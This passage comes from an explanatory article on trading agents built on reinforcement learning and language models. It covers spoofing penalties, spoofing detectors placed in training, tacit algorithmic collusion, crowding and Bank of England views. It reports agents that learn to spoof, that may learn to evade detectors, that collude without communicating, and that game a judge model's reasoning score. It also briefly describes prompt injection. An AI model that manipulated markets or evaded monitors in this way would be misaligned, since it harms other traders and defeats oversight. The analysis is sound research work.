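which is 2,000 in this case, and 100,000 if regulators detect only one sequence in a thousand.

Discounting weakens the fine further, because enforcement can take years. With daily steps and γ = 0.99, the fine of 1,000 counts as about 7 if it arrives 500 trading days later. If the simulator imposes fines at random, the agent may not learn that they exist. With a detection rate of one in a thousand, an agent that spoofs 500 times in training has a 61 per cent chance of never paying a fine. The designer can avoid both problems by subtracting the average fine immediately after each spoofing sequence, but the agent will still spoof whenever the gain exceeds that amount.

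Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, calculated how large a fine has to be to deter spoofing. They modelled an investor with five minutes to sell 30 Intel shares, priced at about 100 each. The investor can place false buy orders to attract buyers, but faces an expected fine for every second those orders stay in the book. They estimated the model from Nasdaq data, worked out the best strategy for each size of fine and simulated it 10,000 times.

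| Expected fine per second of spoofing | Shares bought through false orders | Average proceeds before fines |
|---|---|---|
| Investor cannot spoof | 0 | 2,999.69 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 2,999.69 |
| 0.027 | 4.5 | 3,006.76 |
| 0 | 9.6 | 3,011.82 |

A fine of 0.027 a second reduces the extra proceeds from spoofing by about 40 per cent, and at 0.04 the investor never spoofs. The higher rate adds up to 12 over the five minutes, so if regulators caught one such sale in a thousand, the actual fine would have to be 12,000 for a holding worth 3,000. With no fine, spoofing raises the final share price by about 52 cents. The model probably overstates the gain from spoofing, because it assumes that other traders fully believe the false orders.

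In a simulator, the designer can penalise manipulation every time and far more heavily than any regulator would, but the simulator must be able to recognise it. A reward based on realistic fines also creates a legal problem. The firm has effectively written down how profitable spoofing must be before its agent should do it, and a court could treat that as evidence of intent.

### Why potential-based shaping can't help

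Potential-based shaping, the technique of Ng, Harada and Russell that helps a market maker learn faster, may look like a gentler way to steer an agent away from manipulation. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each reward

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose the potential is −10 when the agent has decoy orders in the book and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, placing the decoys lowers the reward by 9.9. Cancelling them one step later adds 10, which is worth 9.9 after discounting, so the agent recovers the whole penalty by cancelling.

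The same thing happens with any potential. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof. Over an episode of T steps, the added rewards cancel out except for

γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The agent's policy doesn't affect the first state, and in a long discounted episode the term for the last state shrinks toward zero. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so if manipulation was the best policy before shaping, it still is. In a short episode the last term can matter, but a spoofer usually has no decoy orders left in the order book by then.

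*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also restates the converse, that an added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment only if it is potential-based. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) warns that an arbitrary added reward can change the best policy. This is normally a reason to avoid such rewards, but when the best policy is to manipulate the market, the designer needs to change it.

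### Putting a detector in the training loop

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested two ways of using a spoofing detector during training. The detector gives the agent's last 20 order actions a score Θ between 0 and 1, where 1 means they look like spoofing.

With reward scaling, a profit r counts as

r × (1 − Θ)

A profit of 1,000 with a score of 0.9 becomes a reward of 100. Spoofing still earns the agent a higher reward if honest trading earns less than 100, so scaling fails when manipulation is much more profitable than honest trading and the score isn't very close to 1. Byrd scales only the rewards from profitable sales, which is sensible because scaling losses too would shrink them whenever the agent appeared to be spoofing.

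With re-ranking, the detector changes the agent's choice of action instead of its reward. Byrd's agent estimates the long-run value Q of each action and then chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to e^Q. Before each choice, the program adds each possible action to the recent history and scores the result. The probabilities then become proportional to

e^(Q × (1 − Θ))

Suppose the agent can choose between an honest action with a value of 1 and a manipulative one with a value of 3. Without the detector, it chooses manipulation 88 per cent of the time. A detector score of 0.9 reduces this to 33 per cent, but even a score of 1 leaves it at 27 per cent.

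The formula can make a suspicious action more likely, because multiplying a negative value by 1 − Θ brings it closer to zero. If the manipulative action has a value of −2, the agent chooses it about 5 per cent of the time without the detector and 23 per cent of the time when the detector gives it a score of 0.9. A safer version would multiply each action's probability by 1 − Θ and then rescale the probabilities so that they add to 1. The agent would then never choose an action with a score of 1, unless every available action had that score.

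Re-ranking also has to continue after launch. The agent's value estimates still include the full profit from spoofing, so it could start spoofing again if the detector were switched off.

### Byrd's experiment

Byrd used ABIDES, an open-source market simulator in which every trader can react to the others. His market had 500 traders who placed random orders around a private estimate of the share's value, 500 who bought when the price was below their estimate and sold when it was above, and 10 fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book. The experimental agent's messages reached the exchange in 33 billionths of a second, while those of the fast traders took at least 21 millionths.

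To train the detector, Byrd wrote a spoofing program by hand and ran it in this market. Over 1,160 simulated days, some of them with the program in an honest mode, he recorded every trader's orders and cancellations and divided them into sequences of 20. He labelled a sequence as spoofing if it came from the spoofing program. This gave 2.6 million sequences, of which 3.2 per cent were spoofing. The detector was a neural network whose only inputs were whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. On about 520,000 sequences that Byrd had kept out of training, it gave 36 false alarms and missed one spoofing sequence.

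Byrd then replaced the spoofing program with agents trained by Q-learning. An agent could buy a fixed number of shares immediately, place a buy order slightly below the current price, refresh that order, cancel it, sell its shares, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss whenever it sold, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. No single action was a complete spoofing sequence, so an agent had to discover the combination itself. A restricted agent could only buy immediately, sell, or do nothing. Each agent trained for 10 simulated days and then traded for 10 more, and Byrd ran each version ten times.

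The table gives daily averages in dollars and includes two fixed rules that Byrd wrote for comparison. The last column excludes the fastest of the ten order-book traders, whose results Byrd reports separately.

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Profit per order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rule | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Fixed spoofing rule | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
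| Restricted learning agent | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Unconstrained learning agent | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Learning agent with reward scaling | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Learning agent with re-ranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

The unconstrained agent earned about 150 times as much as the restricted one, and its high detector score is strong evidence that it learned to spoof. Its profit of 61,764 comes from runs with buy orders of 2,500 shares, but the score of 0.755 is an average over all the order sizes Byrd tested. With orders of 1,500 shares, the agent earned 120,997 a day.

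At these profits, even if regulators had a 5 per cent chance each day of catching the unconstrained agent, the fine would have to be about 1.2 million for each day of spoofing to make restricted trading equally attractive.

### Did the guided agents stop spoofing?

Byrd concludes that the two agents guided by the detector achieved high profits "without learning to spoof". He acknowledges that he equates spoofing with a high detector score. His conclusion holds under that definition, but other figures in his results make it doubtful that the guided agents were harmless.

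The order-book traders lost an average of about 84,000 to 86,000 each with the guided agents, compared with less than 2,000 with the restricted agent. The order-book traders and the fastest trader, ten in all, lost a total of about 768,000 a day with re-ranking and 786,000 with reward scaling. They lost 14,000 with the restricted agent and 7.0 million with the unconstrained one. The detector therefore prevented almost nine tenths of the losses, but the remaining losses were more than 50 times as large as with the restricted agent.

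These losses don't prove that the guided agents manipulated the market. Most of the money went to the 1,000 slower traders, and Byrd suggests that the order-book traders had been exploiting them. A large buy order can also mislead traders who rely on the order book even if its owner wants it to fill.

The guided agents' detector score fell by 94 per cent, but their profit fell by only 65 per cent. If re-ranking had simply made them spoof less often, both should have fallen by roughly the same proportion. The agents may have found an honest use for waiting orders. Neither the restricted agent nor the fixed honest rule placed any, so the experiment can't show how much such orders could earn honestly. The agents may also have found a form of spoofing that the detector doesn't recognise. Byrd doesn't report how many of the guided agents' orders were cancelled or filled, which would help to distinguish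 these explanations.

An agent's profit is also not a reliable measure of the harm it causes. When Byrd increased the unconstrained agent's orders from 1,500 to 2,500 shares, its profit fell by half, but the average loss of the order-book traders rose from 547,000 to 757,000.

The unconstrained agent occasionally suffered very large losses, probably when its decoy orders filled by accident. Both forms of guidance eliminated these losses, which was one clear advantage for the agent's owner.

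### What the detector actually learned

The detector was tested on sequences from the same simulator and the same hand-written spoofing program as its training sequences, so its near-perfect result shows only that it learned to recognise that program. Even a version given only whether each action placed or cancelled an order, and not whether the order was to buy or sell, missed just 18 spoofing sequences and gave 556 false alarms. The program's pattern of cancellations was evidently very distinctive in this market. Byrd lists no conventional market makers among the other traders. In a real market, where market makers cancel orders constantly, the same detector would probably give many more false alarms.

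Byrd acknowledges that the method can prevent only behaviour the detector recognises, and recommends using several detectors together. He also cites a 2020 paper by Wang and Wellman in which an agent trained against a detector learned to avoid it. A firm should therefore reserve at least one detector for testing. If the agent scores well on the training detector but badly on the test detector, it may have learned to evade the first without giving up manipulation.

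A spoofing detector that checks only orders and cancellations will miss manipulation through social media posts, however accurate it is. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) let a trading agent choose how positive or negative its posts should be, and a language model wrote them. Another simulated trader read the posts and traded on their tone. The agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value, and it learned to increase that reward by manipulating the tone of its posts.

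### Later attempts at compliant training

In a short student report from Byrd's group, *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, Warlick (2024) repeated part of the experiment with a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of actions with a neural network instead of a table. This agent also learned to spoof when it could place and cancel limit orders, but it often learned to profit without spoofing. Warlick suggests the network was better at inferring hidden patterns in the market. If so, a more capable agent might have less need to manipulate, but Warlick doesn't report how often each outcome occurred.

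Warlick's new detector was 99.9 per cent accurate, the same as the earlier one. Accuracy can make a detector of rare behaviour look better than it is. On Byrd's data, a detector that never flagged anything would have been 96.8 per cent accurate. Warlick also found that detection became impractical when several agents shared information and sent orders through separate connections, because someone looking for spoofing would have to test every possible group of connections. With 20 connections, there are more than a million groups. A firm has an easier task than an outsider because it knows which agents are its own and can combine their orders into one record before scoring them.

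In *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits* (2025), Borjigin and He trained an agent to sell a large order across several exchanges. The rules capped the agent's share of trading volume, limited how far below the market price it could sell, and prohibited it from trading with itself. A filter corrected any order that broke the volume or price limit before it reached the simulated market, and the agent received a penalty in proportion to the attempted breach. Borjigin and He report no violations and lower trading costs than standard methods that spread sales over time or in proportion to volume.

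The filter largely guarantees the compliance result. The agent couldn't trade with itself anyway, because it only sold. It can still exceed the volume limit, because the filter has to estimate how much the market will trade. If the filter allows the agent 10 per cent of an expected 10,000 shares but only 5,000 shares trade, the agent's 1,000 shares make up 20 per cent of the volume.

Their system also produces a cryptographic proof that the agent obeyed its rules, which an auditor can check without seeing the trades. This could be useful to a regulator, but the proof covers only the three rules in the program, and none of them would identify a decoy order.

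### What to measure besides the detector score

A designer can run the same simulated days with the trained agent and with an honest agent of similar size, then compare other traders' losses. Comparing the trained agent with no agent would be misleading, because any successful competitor takes some profit from others. If other traders lose much more with the trained agent, the designer should find out which of its actions cause the losses. Comparing prices also helps, because a price that rises while the agent sells and falls back afterwards suggests manipulation even when the detector score is low.

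The designer should count cancelled orders separately by size and by side of the book. A high overall cancellation rate reveals little about a market maker. An agent is more suspicious if its small sell orders usually fill while its large buy orders almost never do, particularly if it cancels the buy orders just after a sale.

The designer can also test how much the trained agent's profit depends on quick cancellation by rerunning it in a simulator where every order must wait a minute before the agent can cancel it. A spoofer should lose profit in this test, but an honest market maker will lose some too, because it can't update its prices during the wait. To tell them apart, the designer can run a second test that lets the agent cancel freely but hides its waiting orders from other traders, while still allowing those orders to fill. A market maker that earns the spread should keep much of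 its profit, while a spoofer should lose most of it because other traders can't react to its hidden orders.

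## Several learning agents in one market

Byrd's agents learned to spoof among traders whose rules never changed. In a real market, rival firms may also be training agents, and each agent's best policy then depends on what the others have learned. Agents rewarded only for profit can learn to compete less with one another, which cannot happen when only one agent is learning. They can also all sell at the same moment because their owners gave them similar risk limits, even though none of them profits from it.

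### Why rivals might hold back

Suppose two agents both know that a share is worth 1.20 more than its current price. Each share they buy raises the price by 0.001, and all purchases in a round fill at the final price.

| Agents' behaviour | Shares bought | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 each | 0.80 | 160 each |
| Both hold back | 300 each | 0.60 | 180 each |
| Only one holds back | 300 and 450 | 0.75 | 135 and 202.50 |

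When both buy 400, neither can earn more by changing only its own order. They would each earn 20 more if both bought 300, but in a single round this restraint would break down because either could gain another 22.50 by buying 450 instead.

If the agents meet every day, each can buy 300 as long as the price is consistent with its rival doing the same, and switch to 400 for a while when the price rises too far. A rival that buys more than 300 gains 22.50 once and then loses 20 in every round of competition. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, two such rounds cost it 39.40, so it does better to keep buying 300. Even if the competition never ended, an agent would prefer the one-time gain only with a discount factor below 0.53, which is too low for a designer who wants long-term growth.

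### Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning agents would find this kind of restraint by themselves. Their market extends a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each round, a few informed agents learn what an asset is worth and place orders, while noise traders buy or sell at random. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets the price. Each informed agent's reward is

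(value − price) × shares bought

with sales as negative numbers. Nothing in this formula mentions the other agents.

The agents use Q-learning. As Goldstein (2026) explains in a presentation for the European Central Bank, each keeps a table with the expected payoff of every action in every state, and blends new experience into it:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state)

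The agents can't communicate, but they can respond to past prices, which partly reflect what their rivals did.

To measure collusion, the researchers compare the agents' average profit with two benchmarks, the profit under competition and the profit of a perfect cartel:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In the example above, an average profit of 175 gives a Δ of (175 − 160)/(180 − 160), or 0.75. A high Δ doesn't always mean much extra profit. With two agents, a perfect cartel earns only an eighth more than competing agents do. With ten agents in the same market, it would earn three times as much as competing agents, because competition among ten leaves so little profit.

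Dou and colleagues found that the agents reliably earned more than the competitive profit, and in some settings nearly as much as a cartel would. The market became less liquid and its prices less informative. In the example, the price is 0.60 below the share's true value when the agents hold back, compared with 0.40 when they don't.

### Punishment and shared mistakes

The agents reach these profits in different ways depending on how much noise there is in the market.

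When there is little noise, the agents learn price-trigger strategies like the one in the example. Buying 450 shares instead of 300 raises the price by an extra 0.15. If random orders typically move the price by 0.02, the other agent can easily notice the extra rise and start competing.

If random orders typically move the price by 1.00, an extra 0.15 is invisible and no agent can punish its rival reliably. The agents still hold back, because of an error in how they learn. Suppose an agent's rival is buying 400. Buying 400 earns the agent 160 on average, and buying 300 earns 150. Then the agent buys 400 in a round when noise traders push the price up by 1.00, and loses 240. With α = 0.1, and ignoring future rewards, its estimate for buying 400 falls to

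0.9 × 160 + 0.1 × (−240) = 120

That is below 150, so the agent switches to 300. The agent experiments less as training goes on, so it may never try 400 often enough to correct the estimate. The same price move would lower the estimate for 300 by 30 instead of 40. Noise affects large orders more, so the agent is more likely to give up on them by mistake. Goldstein calls this over-pruning and labels it "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price triggers.

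The mistake raises an agent's profit only if the rival makes it too. An agent that buys 300 while its rival buys 400 earns 150 and the rival earns 200, but when both buy 300, each earns 180. A designer who tested the agent against a competitive opponent would therefore see it trade a little too cautiously and would not detect the collusion.

According to earlier drafts of the paper, price triggers appear only when prices are also fairly inefficient, while the learning bias persists in both efficient and noisy markets.

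Neither route involves an agreement. Goldstein points out that authorities detect human collusion through explicit communication or shared intent, so existing methods may miss agents that get the same result without either.

### Market makers that learn

Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo studied Q-learning market makers that set prices for clients who knew more about the asset than the market makers did. The market makers learned to protect themselves from informed clients and to update their prices after each trade, much as economic theory predicts. But they charged more than the competitive price. The mark-up fell as the number of market makers rose, and tended to be smaller when clients had a greater information advantage. Agents rewarded for profit therefore learned to manage risk better than they learned to undercut one another.

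### Would this happen outside a simulation?

One objection is that trading agents would take too long to learn to collude. In the best-known experiment on algorithmic collusion, published by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in 2020, two sellers using Q-learning to set prices needed about 850,000 rounds on average to learn their strategies with typical settings. That would take about 3,400 years at one decision per trading day, but only 36 trading days at one decision per second. The objection is therefore strong for portfolio managers and much weaker for market makers.

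A firm can also train its agent in a simulator, where it can play many rounds quickly. But the agent would learn to cooperate with its training partners, not with the agents it meets after launch. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn tested this in 2022 by taking pricing agents that had learned to collude and pairing them with new partners. Collusion consistently broke down, except when the researchers restricted the strategies that the agents could use, which made them less dependent on one particular partner.

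Another objection is that the experiments use a few nearly identical agents. Calvano and colleagues found that Δ fell from 85 per cent with two sellers to 64 with three and 56 with four, so adding one or two competitors reduced collusion but didn't eliminate it. The choice of algorithm may matter more. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared pricing agents that learned only from the price they had charged with agents that also worked out what every other price would have earned. The second kind set almost competitive prices. Similarly, an agent that recalculated the value of large orders in every round seems unlikely to keep underrating them.

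Real markets also change, and a pattern that takes months to learn may stop working before the agents have settled on it. For example, new competitors may enter, and any trader who doesn't hold back can profit from agents that do.

Goldstein responds to doubts about the realism of these simulations by arguing that they have an advantage over laboratory experiments with people, because the simulated algorithms are themselves the subject of study. This argument is convincing only if firms use similar algorithms. Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England noted in 2024 that the Dutch regulator's survey of trading firms had found that they mostly used simple statistical models, though most considered reinforcement learning promising.

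The closest field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted pricing software. They had to infer adoption from changes in pricing patterns, but the result is hard to explain if the software only helped each station price better on its own.

The shared learning bias seems a more realistic danger than price triggers, because an agent carries the bias from the simulator into any market it joins, while price triggers depend on how a particular rival responds. But the bias is also easier for a single firm to fix.

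### Agents that plan ahead

Ordinary Q-learning agents react to the current state. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) examines agents with an explicit planning module, which predicts how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. Knowledge at Wharton presents this research for a general audience in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

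The model has three kinds of trader. Positive-feedback investors buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing, but only within limits. A small number of informed speculators can together push the price away from its true value and then sell to the feedback investors.

Suppose a share is worth 100 and every 100 shares traded move the price by 1. Two speculators buy 200 shares each at an average of 102, which takes the price to 104. Feedback investors respond by buying 600 shares at an average of 107, and the price reaches 110. If the speculators now sell together, they receive an average of 108 and earn 1,200 each. If the price later returns to 100, the feedback investors lose 4,200.

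Mizuta's experiment showed that a single agent can also exploit trend followers. In Dou's simulations, informed rivals learn to join in, although they should normally stop this by selling as soon as the price is too high.

This is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the price has reached 110, either speculator can sell first at an average of 109, leaving the other to sell at 107. The first seller makes 1,400 and the second 1,000, so a plan that suited both at the start no longer does. Punishment is also weak when no large bubble forms, because the traders then have little to lose. Dou reports that the agents nevertheless found workable strategies without communicating, based on what he calls compounded price-trigger rules. When feedback trading was strong, they settled on creating and exploiting bubbles, including negative ones, in which they pushed the price too low.

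The result depends on limits on how much the arbitrageurs can sell. If they could sell enough shares at 104, the price would never reach 110. The result is therefore most relevant to markets where short selling is expensive and many investors follow trends. It gives little reason to expect coordinated bubbles in every market where planning agents trade.

### Three rewards, three kinds of trader

Researchers can also study mixed markets by giving agents different rewards. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) defines an arbitrageur, a manipulator and a herd-follower entirely by their rewards. All three control their exposure in the same environment, and the researchers trained each with two learning algorithms: a deep Q-network and REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy directly.

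In a pilot with hourly data on three cryptocurrencies, the herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, and the manipulators had the fewest and longest. The arbitrageurs had the steadiest Sharpe ratios, although their returns were more volatile.

Aldridge and colleagues conclude that regulators should tailor their rules to behaviour instead of setting uniform limits on volatility or turnover. Their figures suggest that a limit on volatility could restrict arbitrageurs while missing manipulators. However, three cryptocurrencies are a small basis for regulation. A regulator would also have to identify the manipulators first, whereas the researchers already knew who they were because they had written the rewards.

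### When a shared limit makes everyone sell

Agents can harm a market together without colluding. One way is crowding, in which agents with similar positions and similar risk limits may all try to sell at once.

Suppose ten firms each run an agent that has invested its whole account in the same share, now at its peak price of 100. Each agent sells everything when its drawdown reaches its limit, and each agent's sale lowers the price by 2. Bad news then lowers the price to 90.

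| Agents and drawdown limits | Agents that sell | Final price | Average loss of those that sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 10% | 1 | 88 | 11% |
| Ten agents, all 10% | 10 | 70 | 20% |
| Ten agents, 10%, 11%, 12% … 19% | 10 | 70 | 20% |
| Ten agents, 10%, 13%, 16% … 37% | 1 | 88 | 11% |

The limit works almost perfectly when the agent is tested alone, but leads to twice the intended loss when ten agents use it. Giving the agents slightly different limits doesn't help, because the first sale lowers the price to 88, which triggers the agents with limits of 11 and 12 per cent, and their sales trigger others. To prevent this, the gaps between limits have to be larger than the price drop each sale causes.

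Selling gradually doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. With a multiple of 1.5 and an account of 100,000, the drawdown floor described earlier makes an agent sell about 150 worth of shares when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose a hundred such agents sell and push the price down by another 0.5 per cent. That fall makes them sell again, half as much as before, and each later round is half the size of the previous one. The total fall is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 per cent. With two hundred agents, each round of selling causes another just as large, and only outside buyers can stop the fall. In October 1987, many American funds followed a rule of this type, known as portfolio insurance, and their selling added to the crash.

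Crowding and collusion need different remedies. Collusion raises the agents' profits and can continue unnoticed for years in calm markets. A regulator who looked only for unusual profits would miss crowding, which costs the agents money and may not show until prices fall.

The danger already exists without learning agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes highly leveraged hedge funds using similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. According to the Bank's market intelligence, hedge funds that were cutting their borrowing helped to push up French bond yields, though the effects on other markets were limited.

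### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England has discussed these risks in more detail than most regulators. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a May 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall imagined two trading agents, one of which, "Val", looks for mispriced assets. Hall worried that money would flow to the most successful design until most traders used similar models, leaving the market efficient in normal times but fragile in a shock. He acknowledged that new models might increase diversity at first.

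"Flo", a hypothetical trading agent, predicts what other traders will do. Hall warned that such an agent might learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits and begin to amplify shocks deliberately. The tendency could stay hidden on ordinary days, so he wanted stress tests to search for it. He also argued that managers must remain responsible for what their algorithms do. These were his own views about possible future systems, not observations of the market.

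In October 2025, MPs heard that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was waiting to see what happened, and said it was running simulations that focused on herding.

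In a June speech, *Agents of change*, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability said that firms need to control their own models, but authorities also need to observe and contain what the models do together (Breeden, 2026). Her list of possible remedies includes building public policy aims into agents' objective functions. In a reward, this could mean a penalty for selling when the market is already under stress. The agent's owner would bear the cost while everyone shared the benefit, so few firms would add such a penalty voluntarily.

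By November 2026, the warnings had become more urgent. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's warning that autonomous agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Two weeks later, the Bank of England reported that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

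The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee still thinks firms make limited use of AI agents in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46 per cent of respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial firms in general, so it can't show how many agents are trading.

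### Market-wide kill switches

Breeden also asks whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raises this as a research question, not as Bank policy.

American stock markets have circuit breakers that pause trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7 or 13 per cent in a day and end trading for the day if it falls by 20 per cent. In the example with ten agents, a pause at 90 wouldn't remove anyone's reason to sell. It would help only if it gave other investors time to decide that the share was cheap. If agents learned that a pause was coming, they might sell earlier to avoid being unable to sell during it.

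A kill switch that stopped only learning agents would let other investors keep trading, but it would also remove any buy orders the agents had in the market. If the agents had become the main market makers, stopping them could turn a fall in prices into a collapse. The exchange would also have to know which orders came from learning agents. No emergency switch would do much about collusion, because collusion doesn't cause the sort of disruption that would trigger one.

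### What one designer can do

A designer can reduce the learning bias by having the agent estimate what it would have earned with other order sizes, if the simulator models price impact well. The agent should also train against varied rivals, including some trained by other people, so that it doesn't learn to cooperate with copies of itself. To check for price triggers, the designer can force one rival to trade aggressively for a few rounds. An agent that competes harder for a while and then returns to small orders may be punishing its rival, but it may also be responding sensibly to a change in price.

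To account for crowding, the simulator should include other funds that sell before the agent does. In the ten-agent example, an owner who can't afford to lose more than 10 per cent needs a smaller position, because a limit on when to sell can't guarantee the sale price. If the agent keeps half its account in cash, it loses only 10 per cent of its account when it sells at the average exit price of 80.

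No firm can see its rivals' positions, rewards or risk limits, so it can't know how crowded its trades are. Asking rivals could create a legal problem, since competitors who agree on how their agents will trade may be forming a cartel. A regulator can collect this information from every firm and test the agents together. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) goes further and suggests that authorities should build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of firms, and prepare emergency facilities that act automatically. Support that has to wait for a committee meeting may come too late in a crisis that develops within minutes.

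## Trading agents built on language models

The agents in the last section learned to trade from a reward. Many newer agents run on a language model, a program trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions, usually for purposes unrelated to trading. The owner states the goal in words, such as "grow this account without taking big risks".

### A goal in words

A reward changes an agent's policy during training, whereas an instruction is part of the input to a policy that has already been trained. If the owner writes "maximise long-term growth", no program measures the growth and corrects the model, so the instruction works only as far as earlier training has prepared the model to carry it out. The betting models in KellyBench received this exact instruction and still lost money.

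When an instruction leaves a choice open, a language model falls back on habits from its earlier training. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026), software engineer Jake Nesler built an agent on Anthropic's model Claude that kept choosing large, well-known companies. He repeatedly had to push it towards the riskier trades he wanted. Models also differ in how often they trade. In a contest described in Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 under the same instruction.

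A specific rule can have a stronger effect than its wording implies. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, added one sentence to the instructions of an agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna, asking it to hold 30 per cent cash in uncertain or falling markets. The share of the account in stocks fell by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and the largest drawdown by 9.4. Read literally, the rule could lower the share by at most 30 points, and only if the agent would otherwise have been fully invested and markets were always uncertain or falling. The model apparently treated the sentence as a general request for caution.

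Words can also express rules that are very hard to put into a reward formula. "Never place an order you intend to cancel" is a fair summary of the American spoofing ban, and a language model can compare its own plan with it, but nothing forces the model to follow it. The model also receives both its instructions and its news as text, so an outsider can hide an instruction in a web page that the model reads. This attack, called prompt injection, can change an agent's goal while it is trading, which a news story can't do to a reward formula.

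### Reading the news for another agent

In the most limited design, the language model turns news into a score, such as −1 for bad news to 1 for good, and a conventional agent places all the orders based on that score and prices. *FinSMART* (2026), one of several recent systems of this type, trains the language model itself with a reward based on market prices. Language models can also give broader advice. *Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Trading* (Darmanin and Vella, 2025) has them write strategies to guide a reinforcement learning agent, and reports better returns and lower risk than without the guidance. In both cases the trading agent still has its own reward, so the earlier sections on growth, risk and manipulation apply to it.

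A news score helps only if it predicts prices. Among 56 large American companies, Wang found practically no correlation (0.004) between the news score and the next five days' return relative to SPY. Mistimed headlines can make news look more valuable than it is. A simple rule that bought after good company news and sold short after bad news earned 0.32 per cent per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07 per cent per trade with the correct publication times. Many of the headlines had appeared after the market closed, so no trader could have used them at that day's closing price.

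### Training a language model with trading rewards

A designer can also train the language model to trade. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write a report on a stock and finish with one of five ratings, from strong sell to strong buy. To decide which rating was right on a given day, they took the stock's returns over the following 3, 7 and 15 days and divided each by its recent volatility:

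signal = 0.3 × r₃/σ₃ + 0.5 × r₇/σ₇ + 0.2 × r₁₅/σ₁₅

For each stock, the 15 per cent of days with the highest signal are labelled "strong buy", the next 32 per cent "buy", the next 38 per cent "hold", the next 12 per cent "sell" and the last 3 per cent "strong sell". The model's reward depends on these labels and on the structure and evidence of its report.

The labels are ranks within each stock's own history, so nearly half of all days count as buys, even for a stock that fell all year. Ranking also gives the same lowest label whether the stock then fell by 10 per cent or by 60, so the penalty doesn't grow with the size of the loss the way it does under a log-wealth reward.

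Other designs reward returns more directly. *FinWorld* (2025) describes training a language model on realised or risk-adjusted trading returns. *Alpha-R1* (2025) rewards returns above a benchmark, adjusted by another language model's assessment of the reasoning. In a rising market, a model can beat a benchmark just by choosing stocks that move more than the benchmark. It can also exploit the assessment by learning to write reasoning that the other model rates highly.

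All four of these systems use a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's reward becomes

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can undo a risk penalty. Suppose the model generates two answers, one that holds cash and one that sells options that earn 0.1 per cent in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 60 per cent in the other. The options lose about 0.5 per cent on average. But the better answer gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. Selling options wins 99 comparisons out of 100, so training favours it. Switching to log wealth doesn't help, because it makes the loss larger but the division cancels the difference. Subtracting the group average without dividing avoids the problem.

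Xiao and colleagues tested Trading-R1 on prices from June to August 2024. It earned 8.1 per cent trading Nvidia, 5.8 per cent trading Apple and 3.3 per cent trading SPY, and beat the much larger GPT-4.1 on five of six assets. The results tables don't include the return from holding each asset. Over those months, the S&P 500, which SPY tracks, rose by about 7 per cent and Apple by about 19, so holding either would have earned more than Trading-R1 did. However, Trading-R1's largest drawdown on SPY was only 1.5 per cent. The paper also gives two different Sharpe ratios for Nvidia, 2.72 and 1.88.

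### Why old prices are a poor test

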